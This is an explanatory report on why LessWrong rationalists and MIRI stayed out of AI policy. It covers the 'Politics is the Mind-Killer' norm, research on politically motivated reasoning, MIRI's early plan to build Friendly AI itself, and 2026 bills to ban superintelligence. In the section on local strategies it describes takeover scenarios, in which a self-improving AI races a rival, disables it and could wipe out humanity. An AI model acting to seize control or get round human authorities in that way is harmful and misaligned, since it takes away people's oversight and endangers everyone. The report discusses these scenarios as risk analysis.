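# Why rationalists avoided politics and came late to AI governance

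## Who are the rationalists, and what is AI governance?

The rationalists are a loose community that formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs, above all the forum LessWrong. Its members want to reason better, by which they mean holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that achieve their goals. Many of them also believe that AI could kill everyone, and some worked on that danger full time when hardly anybody else took it seriously. AI governance is the work of studying and making the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Despite their early concern about AI, rationalists mostly did not found this field, and one explanation is that they had taught themselves to stay away from politics.

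### Where the community came from

The community's oldest AI organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is older than its blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now describes the founders' goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's early tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" then meant a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity, and the founders meant to build one themselves. MIRI has since reversed its position and wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its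 makers intend.

The interest in reasoning centered on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the blog's general theme as how people can see the world more accurately despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of daily posts, which readers call the Sequences, and in early 2009 he used them as the initial content for a new site, LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, the site described itself at the time as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality".

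LessWrong was never a big site, and its *History of Less Wrong* puts the early peak at a little over 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting, partly because the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area had grown and partly because they were busy with other projects. Scott Alexander, one of the site's most widely read authors, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Bloom writes that activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared LessWrong dead. In 2017 a new team under Oliver Habryka took over the site.

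Those dates count slightly against the idea that LessWrong's customs kept people out of policy. The two best-known university centres for AI governance opened in 2018 and 2019, so the forum was at its emptiest just before the field took shape. A rule of conduct on a half-deserted website seems too weak to keep people out of a profession, unless they had absorbed it years earlier and still followed it, which is possible. The community also had no membership list and no leaders who could decide whether "the rationalists" would enter politics, so what it did was the sum of what a few organisations and many individuals did.

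### How rationalists differ from effective altruists

Outsiders often confuse the rationalists with effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Effective altruists start from an ethical commitment to count people's interests equally wherever they live, and to spend their money and working lives where they help most. Rationalists start from the question of how to think clearly, which someone can care about a great deal without accepting any duty to strangers. AI has been the central concern of the rationalists around MIRI from the start, while effective altruists treat it as one of several causes and also give a lot of money to global health and animal welfare.

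In practice, both involve the same people and the same funders. By July 2022, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist grantmaker, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It had also received nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grantmaker in the same circles, and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. LessWrong had received nearly $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, the EA Forum reports.

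This overlap makes it harder to say who the "others" are in the claim that others set the agenda. A policy researcher who grew up reading LessWrong and lived on an effective altruist grant could belong to either group. The distinction still matters because the two groups had different customs about politics, and the explanation being tested is about the rationalists' custom.

### Four kinds of policy work

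"Working on AI policy" can mean writing a paper or paying for a television advertisement, and many people who do one never do the other. This report therefore distinguishes four activities.

Researchers study what rules would work and what they would cost. This is the main work of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, and of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington.

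Advisers help officials who already have a decision to make, and some work inside the government. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). His technical research led to his government role, so years spent on technical work were not always lost to policy.

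Lobbyists press legislators to adopt a particular measure, and may write it for them. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, had drafted it, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It was a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

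Campaigners try to change who holds office. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, Public First, a funding group whose donors include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, a rival network that wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of those candidates were running in safe seats, so its record is less impressive than it looks.

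A group can be late to one of these activities without being late to all of them. It might, for example, publish policy research for a decade and never meet a legislator. Under US law, a charity may publish research freely and lobby within limits, but it may not campaign for candidates. MIRI has had tax-exempt status since 2001, so the law is enough to explain why it stayed out of elections, without a theory about rationalist culture.

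### Superintelligence, frontier training and compute

Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in ways that would matter in court. MIRI's *The Problem* reserves the word for AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of the bill they put before the US Congress in September 2026, sets a much lower threshold. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A lawyer could argue that some products already on sale come close. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial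 Superintelligence Act* describes the first test as superiority to humans in most domains, so the two accounts differ on whether matching human performance is enough. The main test in Sobel's bill is whether a system could seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting round the human authorities, and it includes no comparison with human ability.

The word "superintelligence" can also confuse readers of American government documents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, which appears in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human purposes, so it would include a spam filter. Trump also gave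 his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. This report uses "superintelligence" in its older sense.

Frontier training means training the most capable general AI models of the day. Training repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the usual measure of a training run's scale is its total FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum a second without stopping, they would need about 400 million years to finish 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

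One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would use that number, 10^26, as a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, nobody could commercially deploy a model above the threshold without complying with a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Sanders and Casar would apply their restrictions on advanced AI from 10^25, a tenth of that amount.

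Lawmakers like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, while a model's abilities are much harder to know before it exists. So the Sanders and Casar bill uses a count of operations to trigger its restrictions on advanced AI and a judgement about abilities to trigger its prohibition on superintelligence.

### Pause, halt and ban

A pause is temporary, a halt lasts until stated conditions are met, and a ban is a legal prohibition that may be permanent. People in the debate use the three words loosely, and headline writers use them even more loosely.

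The best-known request for a pause is an open letter of March 2023, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text of a separate bill against new data centres from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes the letter alongside a later appeal, from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories would lift this prohibition once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely, along with strong public support, so it is a ban with conditions for ending it, as a pause would have. It is also narrower than the 2023 letter in one respect, since it would allow models more powerful than GPT-4 but well short of superintelligence.

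MIRI asks for a halt to AI development as a whole until the alignment problem is solved. Sanders and Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, and would also stop advanced AI development until a new federal department had working rules and reviews in place. They call the second measure a pause, but by the definitions above it is a halt, because it has no end date. It could last for years if Congress were slow to set up the department.

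### Timeline, 2000 to 2026

- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute, the later MIRI.
- November 2006: Yudkowsky and Hanson start the blog Overcoming Bias.
- 2007: Yudkowsky publishes the essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer".
- Early 2009: LessWrong opens.
- 2012: The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord found the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; many core members leave LessWrong around this time.
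- 2017: A new team takes over LessWrong.
- 2018–2019: GovAI starts work at Oxford and CSET at Georgetown.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: An open letter asks for a six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4.
- May 2023: Leading AI scientists sign a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
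- October 2025: Hinton, Bengio and others call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- Early September 2026: Sobel introduces ControlAI's bill in the British parliament.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill, which faces long odds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.
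- November 2026: Democrats win Congress after a campaign in which anger over data centres counted, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports.
- Late November 2026: Representative Yassamin Ansari demands a pause and a ban before 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### The claim to test

The claim is that rationalists saw the danger from AI early but stayed out of policy because of their custom of keeping current party politics out of discussion. That custom goes back to the 2007 essay behind LessWrong's *Politics Is The Mind-Killer* page. On this account, academics, think tanks and their funders meanwhile decided which questions AI governance would cover, so the agenda was already set for rationalists who arrived after 2021.

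The order of events fits this explanation, but that is weak support because other causes fit it too. An obvious one is MIRI's early plan, in which a small group would build a Friendly AI without needing any legislature to act. People who believed in that plan had little reason to go into policy, whatever they thought about political argument.

Comparing the four kinds of policy work can help distinguish the explanations. A custom against party politics should discourage electoral campaigning most, because campaigners have to pick a side, and should hardly discourage research into questions such as how to verify a treaty. If rationalists published policy research early and avoided only parties and candidates, the custom is a plausible cause. If they neglected research too, the custom explains their absence only if they applied it far beyond party politics, and the belief that policy would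 not matter is the more likely reason.

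## What does the rationalist norm about politics say, and is its premise true?

The norm about politics began as Yudkowsky's narrow advice to writers not to illustrate points about reasoning with current political disputes. LessWrong's users extended this into a general reluctance to discuss politics, and at least one of them later blamed it for years of staying out of public affairs. The psychology behind the advice is about half right. People are less critical of evidence that favors their own side, but the well-known finding that clever people do this more has not held up well.

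### What Yudkowsky argued in 2007

Yudkowsky published "Politics is the Mind-Killer" on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007, and LessWrong now hosts it. He begins with evolution, arguing that politics was a matter of life and death for our distant ancestors and also determined who got mates, wealth and allies. Taking the wrong side in an argument could be fatal. People who argue about the minimum wage today, he says, still have the instincts that kept those ancestors alive, even though their lives are no longer at risk.

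He offers no research in support of this. When LessWrong reran the essay in 2011, a commenter on *SEQ RERUN: Politics is the Mind-Killer* asked whether there were any citations. The explanation is plausible but hard to test. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, since the advice would be just as good if people reasoned badly about politics for some other reason.

Yudkowsky then makes his best-known claim, that in politics "arguments are soldiers". Once people know which side they are on, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. For example, a supporter of a higher minimum wage might hear an ally wrongly claim that it would end poverty. Correcting the ally would feel disloyal, so the supporter keeps quiet or repeats the claim. Yudkowsky adds that this happens even to people who weigh evidence fairly in their jobs as scientists.

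Yudkowsky's main example comes from AI research on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion that used to follow. A standard exercise is roughly this: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both, so was he a pacifist? Any two clashing generalisations would have worked. Yudkowsky suspects that whoever chose Nixon did it for the pleasure of a dig at Republicans, even though the example distracts students and makes the Republicans among them feel unwelcome in the field. One reader in 2011 couldn't see why a Republican would take "not a pacifist" as an insult. The objection is fair, but it also somewhat supports Yudkowsky's case, because the example had led the reader to argue about Republicans instead of logic.

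So a writer with a point about science or reasoning should take examples from outside politics. If the point is about politics itself, Yudkowsky recommends a remote example, such as Louis XVI in the French Revolution, on which few readers take sides.

He also put limits on this advice, which many readers later forgot. He calls politics an important domain to which each person should apply their own rationality, and he says he isn't asking anyone to be apolitical. He worries about using politics to learn or discuss rationality, though he makes an exception for groups that already reason well. When a topic does involve a political dispute, such as attempts to ban the teaching of evolution, he tells writers to go ahead and asks only that they not blame the whole Republican Party. His advice would therefore have allowed someone to draft and post an AI treaty in 2008.

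### How advice about examples became a custom

Yudkowsky himself kept writing about policy. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, another 2007 essay, he discusses Robin Hanson's proposal for shops that would sell banned products. He had replied that some poor mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. Some people took this as an argument for regulation, but he protested that he had only made a factual observation.

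He returned to the subject on 15 March 2007 in *Blue or Green on Regulation?*, where Blue and Green stand for political parties, after the chariot-racing factions of ancient Constantinople. He asks readers to imagine that each side is mostly right about the flaws in the other's policy, so that free markets do crush people who don't deserve it and regulators are fallible humans with poor incentives. If so, the sensible course is to estimate how much regulation each case needs. That is ordinary policy analysis, and a reader could more easily take these essays as an introduction to it than as a warning against it.

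By January 2012, however, LessWrong had what a user named thomblake called a "no-politics norm". In *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, thomblake argued that the norm went well beyond what Yudkowsky wrote. One commenter complained that a vocal part of the site treated even feminism, the purpose of juries and the choice between democracy and authoritarianism as off limits. Another, who liked the norm, described it as a sliding scale of penalties, with more leeway for respected users than for newcomers. This commenter also listed cases in which the forum could discuss politics if it really needed to. The first, years before AI governance was a profession, was a bill in the US Congress to regulate research on Friendly AI.

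The written rules came later and were milder than the custom. LessWrong's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines*, which the new team issued in September 2017, asked users to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page but let them write what they liked on their personal blogs. The team put these issues in the same class as community gossip and passing news, whereas it banned threats and spam. It argued that political topics spread fast and crowd out others, that people seldom come to agree on them, and that they are often neither tractable nor neglected. The guidelines quote Yudkowsky's sentence that politics is a terrible domain in which to learn rationality, but omit his exception for people who already reason well.

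AI policy would have passed this test easily. In 2017 it was neglected, voters could not have named any party's position on it, and a post on how to verify a treaty would have been just as useful five years later. A rationalist who read the guidelines carefully would have found them closer to encouraging posts on AI policy than discouraging them.

The moderators were firmer about elections. In January 2020, *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* warned that they might hide posts about the US presidential race from the home page and the list of recent discussion. They conceded that the norm had become "a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". They repeated Yudkowsky's argument that political examples make it harder for people to agree on the abstract point. They also argued that political threads attract people who care somewhat less about rationality, who then attract people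 who care even less, while members who dislike politics or fear for their reputations leave.

Even the moderators and old members disagreed about what the rule had been at the previous election. One remembered "basically just a ban". Another remembered people voluntarily following an unwritten norm rather than a hard ban, and could still find some election talk in the archives. A third reader wrote that rationalists could not avoid politics forever, and regretted not learning about it earlier.

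The moderators also made exceptions when a subject seemed urgent. During the pandemic they let one writer's regular coronavirus posts onto the front page, even though the posts openly attacked politicians and health agencies. In August 2021, *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* (Raemon, 2021) summarized the site's customs for writing about politics, which were to read a set of essays first, be especially careful and charitable, and expect little visibility for posts about the news. It said that people who had come to LessWrong to argue about a current controversy should start with other topics. None of this forbade policy work, so if the norm kept rationalists out of AI governance, it did so through a habit broader than the site's written rules.

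### Objections from inside the community

Thomblake wanted to relax the custom slightly and give political activists a thread of their own. Defenders replied that the effects would spread beyond that thread, because readers would learn who was a Blue and who was a Green and would remember it when they voted on posts about statistics. One commenter worried that a Green newcomer who found a few Blue threads would go elsewhere, and that after some years of this the site really would lean Blue, with nobody left to challenge its bad ideas. I find no good answer to this worry in the discussion, and it is a better argument for the norm than the one about evolution.

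A commenter in the same thread made a sharper version of the claim about soldiers. The commenter imagined a crowd wondering whether some birds are an omen against throwing heretics to the lions. Someone who wants to save the heretics could explain that omens are nonsense, but would do better to nod and say that eagles carry the most urgent omens. So backing a bad argument in public can be sensible. Another commenter replied that the danger comes later, when people who have defended their allies' false claims for long enough start to believe them. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't distinguish between public loyalty and private belief.

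In *Politics is hard mode* (2014), Rob Bensinger objected to the slogan "politics is the mind-killer". He quoted Miri Mogilevsky, who found it odd to single out politics when tribalism turns up everywhere. Her example was psychology, where failed attempts to repeat famous studies had led to accusations of "bullying" and "witch-hunts". This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since politics could still be worse than psychology. But Bensinger's replacement, "hard mode", is a video game term, and it suggests that people who find politics too difficult can practise and come back to it. "The mind-killer" doesn't suggest that practice would help.

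The most relevant criticism comes from a reader who wrote on LessWrong in March 2019 that the essay had been a bad influence, partly because they had read it carelessly and missed Yudkowsky's qualifications. The reader concluded that nobody can discuss politics rationally and avoided the subject for years. They thought they would otherwise have reached a position with some influence over policy sooner. Others answered that talk about politics among people with no power matters little, and that a politician who admits to being 80 per cent sure will lose to one who doesn't. The reader's account shows how the norm could have kept rationalists out of AI policy, but it is one person's memory, and the policy areas in question had no stated connection with AI.

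### Does politics damage reasoning?

Psychologists speak of politically motivated reasoning when people judge evidence by whether it favours their own political side. The best-known experiment on it suits a forum full of mathematically able people, because it tested whether skill with numbers protects against the bias. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, measured the numeracy and political outlook of 1,111 American adults and gave each of them one small table to interpret. In one version the table showed the results of a trial of a skin cream:

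| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants saw the counts but not the last column. The right method is to compare the proportions who improved, which were 75 per cent of users (223 of 298) and 84 per cent of non-users (107 of 128), so patients did better without the cream. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream helped.

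The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as data on gun control. The rows were now cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public and cities that had not, and the columns were cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. There were again two versions, one in which the ban worked and one in which it backfired. Because the arithmetic was the same, any difference between the skin cream and gun control results had to come from the subject.

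More numerate people got the skin cream problem right more often, whatever their politics, but on gun control numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited their side. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun control table correctly if the data supported their side than if it contradicted it, compared with about 25 points for the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues attributed this to effort, arguing that numerate people who like the tempting but wrong answer stop there, while those who dislike it do the division and find the mistake.

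If that were right, it would be alarming for rationalists, whose skills would make them better at defending whatever they already believed. Later studies give them less cause for worry. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson, Koppel and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment after committing to a method of analysis, and did not find convincing support for the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also reported a negative result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

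A Swedish experiment points the other way, with numerate participants showing less bias. In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson, Västfjäll and colleagues (2022) gave 1,015 adults similar tables about refugees and crime. When the numbers linked refugees to more crime, people with a nationalist outlook were 18 percentage points more likely to read them correctly than people with a global outlook. When the numbers linked refugees to less crime, the nationalist group was 20 points less likely to read them correctly, so both groups showed bias.

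A deeper problem in interpreting such gaps is that people on opposite sides usually hold different factual beliefs before the experiment starts, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Those beliefs can affect how someone treats new evidence even if they have no loyalty to a party. Suppose one person is 90 per cent sure that gun bans reduce crime and another is only 10 per cent sure. Both read a study that finds bans don't work, from a source that is right three times in four. By the rules of probability, the first should drop to 75 per cent and the second to under 4 per cent. They still disagree widely, and the first has good reason to suspect the study, but neither has reasoned badly.

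Prior beliefs also matter for Kahan's comparison. The gun tables are political, and they concern something people already have beliefs about, whereas hardly anyone has a prior opinion about an imaginary skin cream. Those beliefs can affect how carefully someone checks a table.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of earlier beliefs in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). Across three studies, they measured people's earlier factual beliefs and adjusted for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Cognitive sophistication did not strengthen that effect, but it fairly consistently strengthened the effect of earlier beliefs. Clever people may therefore rely more on what they already believe, in politics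 and perhaps elsewhere.

There is less support for the claim that arguments are soldiers than for the claim that politics biases people. If arguments were literally soldiers, partisans would reject any argument that their leaders oppose. Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this on 4,531 Americans with 48 messages about 24 policy issues. Learning that Donald Trump or Joe Biden disagreed with a message moved his supporters toward his view, often by more than the message moved them the other way. But the messages still persuaded them about as much as they would have if the supporters hadn't known the leader's view.

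As in the comment about bird omens, people also don't always believe what they say in public to support their political side. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber, Hill and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions.

The experiments justify some care with political examples. They don't justify keeping able people away from policy, because they give little reason to think that ability makes the bias worse. They also provide almost no evidence about the moderators' argument about who joins and who leaves. That argument may well be sound, but it is a reason to keep politics off a website and has no bearing on anyone's choice of career.

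### The norm today

AI policy is now a common topic on LessWrong, although some users still think it is discussed too little. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Seehrich and Schmidt (2025) asked why the forum "barely addresses" the subject when political action might give technical research more time. One commenter's explanation was that politics had historically been "the mind-killer on this platform". Another disputed that the forum neglected the subject, guessed that about 15 per cent of all submissions already concerned AI governance and outreach, and made a spreadsheet to check.

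By that commenter's count, 34 per cent of the posts under the forum's "AI" tag were clearly relevant to governance, and another 12 per cent were "maybe". One of the two askers judged the same list by title alone and got only 12 to 15 per cent, which is still far more than you would expect if the subject were taboo. Most of the difference arose because the commenter included anything with a bearing on policy, while the asker included only posts that were mainly about it. The asker accepted four posts and a possible fifth, which implies a total of about 33, and a sample that small could easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

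Several commenters thought the forum was the wrong place to look for policy work. They said people who wanted to do that work had joined campaign groups such as PauseAI or were writing for officials on their own sites, and had little to gain from writing posts for other rationalists. The asker found this persuasive. If the commenters are right, counting posts understates how many rationalists work on policy, and would have in earlier years too.

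The old reluctance to discuss politics now seems to apply mainly to subjects other than AI. In June 2022, a user asked whether there was any way to post about abortion policy on LessWrong without getting many downvotes. But in December 2025, a post proposing a political coalition of people with high standards of honesty and reasoning got 149 points from readers' votes, and in January 2026 a post on what Washington says about advanced AI got 135.

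Some of those who want more technical people in politics still blame researchers' inaction on an aversion more than a rule. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, attributes much of it to an "ugh-field around politics", an aversion strong enough that people avoid even thinking about the subject. The post adds that the aversion can be unlearned, and that more and more people with technical backgrounds are moving into advocacy, often successfully. It is harder to say how much of the aversion came from LessWrong. A commenter on the moderators' 2020 notice remembered being "already pretty uninterested in politics" before the site encouraged that lack of interest further.

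## Why did early rationalists stay out of policy?

Early rationalists stayed out of policy mainly because they had another plan, which predated their norm about politics. MIRI's founders meant to build a Friendly AI themselves, and by 2006 Yudkowsky had worked out an argument that a small group with money and talent had better odds than a political movement. Rationalists also had little standing with officials in the 2000s and many friends at AI companies in the 2010s. The norm probably kept some individual readers away from policy, but it was a minor cause compared with the others.

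### The plan to build it themselves

MIRI began as an engineering project. Yudkowsky's 2001 design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need. In a talk that the institute put online in 2011, he said that nobody gets a Friendly AI unless somebody builds one. "Someone has to do it," he said. "'Someone' is us." He and his colleagues had therefore set up an organisation to build it.

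By MIRI's own later account, its founders first wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 they gave up that assumption and turned to the alignment problem. Legislation had little role in their plans before or after this change. At first, they would have seen regulation as delaying something good. Later, they feared that careless people would build a superhuman AI, and their solution was to build a safe one first.

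MIRI's strategy for 2013 narrowed the work further. After consulting more than twenty advisers, the institute decided to "put less effort into public outreach" and to move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had already handed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. It planned to spend a minority of its research budget on what it called strategic research, which would include questions about governments and arms races. MIRI explained the strategy as a choice about where a small institute could do the most good, and did not cite the dangers of political argument as a reason.

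The institute also rewrote its mission statement that year, as a compromise between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. The statement listed research, raising awareness and advising, and said that MIRI would "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser wrote that he hoped this would not be necessary. By 2013 MIRI's leaders therefore disagreed about whether they should build such an intelligence themselves, but they didn't move any money towards policy as a result. The 2016 papers on MIRI's publications list include "Safely Interruptible Agents", "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" and "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".

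The plan is a good explanation for why early rationalists stayed out of policy. It dates from 2000, seven years before the essay on politics, and the people involved gave it as their reason at the time and spent their money accordingly. But it directly explains the behaviour of only a few employees, and LessWrong had thousands of readers who weren't paid to build anything. Those readers did take some direction from MIRI, though. In 2010 the institute was inviting people who shared its worries to become co-authors and visiting fellows, a much clearer offer than anyone was making to readers who wanted to work on AI policy.

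### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky set out his reasons for preferring a small group in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He sorts ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because one person or small group who refuses can ruin it.
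- A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large existing group, such as a country's voters, its legislature or the member states of the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a particular job done.

Yudkowsky thinks strategies that need everyone's cooperation are unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies, which need most people's cooperation, sometimes work over decades. Supporters have to start a movement, turn it into a recognised force and then beat the opposing factions, and much depends on luck and on whether the public already wants to listen. He warns that history books mostly cover the movements that mattered and leave out the far larger number that came to nothing. He says nobody should try such a strategy unless they are willing to devote their whole life to it, and that even one life won't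 be enough. He thinks local strategies usually look better. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he considers it vastly easier than changing politics across the world.

In Yudkowsky's account, the kind of strategy that can work for AI depends on facts about the technology that are beyond anyone's control. A majoritarian strategy would work if the first powerful AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself, and if a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky suggests that laws could then require researchers to publish their plans for keeping an AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Some mistakes would get through, but it would be enough that most AIs were Friendly.

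He did not expect to live in that world because he thought intelligence would probably rise suddenly, mainly because an AI might improve itself and a small difference in how well it did so could matter enormously. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, a single improvement produces about 1,670 in total before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,160 rounds. The two figures differ by about 0.1 per cent, so a project could go from harmless to unstoppable without its programmers noticing much of a change.

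After such a jump, the first AI would determine everyone's future. Yudkowsky imagines a close race in which one AI invents molecular nanotechnology six hours before another and uses it to shut its rival down. An unfriendly winner can then wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one can stop hostile AIs from ever appearing. Somebody therefore had to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place, but this was extremely hard because they had to do it on the first try and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

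The same scheme also counts against the policies that rationalists now ask for. Yudkowsky classifies slowing down a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy, and says that halting one tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considers impossible. MIRI now asks for a halt. A reader who accepted the 2006 chapter would have considered that request a waste of effort, even if rationalists had no rule about political discussion.

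### Weaknesses in the argument for going local

The comparison between a hundred million dollars and a global political change is unfair to politics. The money is only a means, and a group that has raised it still has to solve a problem that nobody has solved. A political change would itself achieve most or all of the goal. The two strategies should be compared by how likely each is to succeed from start to finish, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate for either.

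He does consider that he might be wrong about the jump. In that case, he says, people could switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly, and the earlier technical work would still be useful, just as cars can drive over a bridge designed for trucks. This is a good argument for doing the technical work, but it doesn't justify neglecting politics in the meantime. By his own account a movement takes decades, so if a group waits to see whether intelligence jumps, and it doesn't, the group will start its movement decades late.

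His doubts about when AI would arrive make this worse. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short introduction to the institute's views, wrote that they couldn't be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades. If it might have been thirty years away, there might have been just about enough time for a majoritarian strategy.

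Some people in the community doubted the small-group plan for other reasons. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, called it risky in a comment on one of Yudkowsky's posts. Another commenter argued that if a small group could solve all the relevant problems in a few decades, a large part of the AI field could probably do it in a fraction of the time once it took the danger seriously, and that this would become more likely as AI visibly approached. The commenter also thought better global governance might arrive first and make everything easier. These objections show that rationalists could argue about whether to rely on the wider world without anyone calling the subject off limits, though not that policy would have worked in 2006.

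MIRI's view of AI in 2010 also made it reasonable to expect less from regulation than people with today's view do. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected then that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight, and that faster hardware would not solve it. A law against having such an insight would be almost impossible to enforce, because anyone might have one at home. Compute thresholds make sense only if dangerous AI needs computers large enough for inspectors to find.

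### Which came first, the argument or the norm?

The chapter and its Korean translation on MIRI's site are both dated 31 August 2006, nearly six months before Yudkowsky published "Politics is the Mind-Killer". So the argument for local strategies can't have come from the custom that grew out of that essay.

It is still possible that both came from a dislike of political argument. Someone who finds it tiresome will be quicker to accept a proof that it isn't needed, and then quicker to advise others against it. The 2006 draft gives this idea little support. In it, Yudkowsky complains that politics is slow and uncertain, as an experienced campaigner might, rather than that it makes people stupid.

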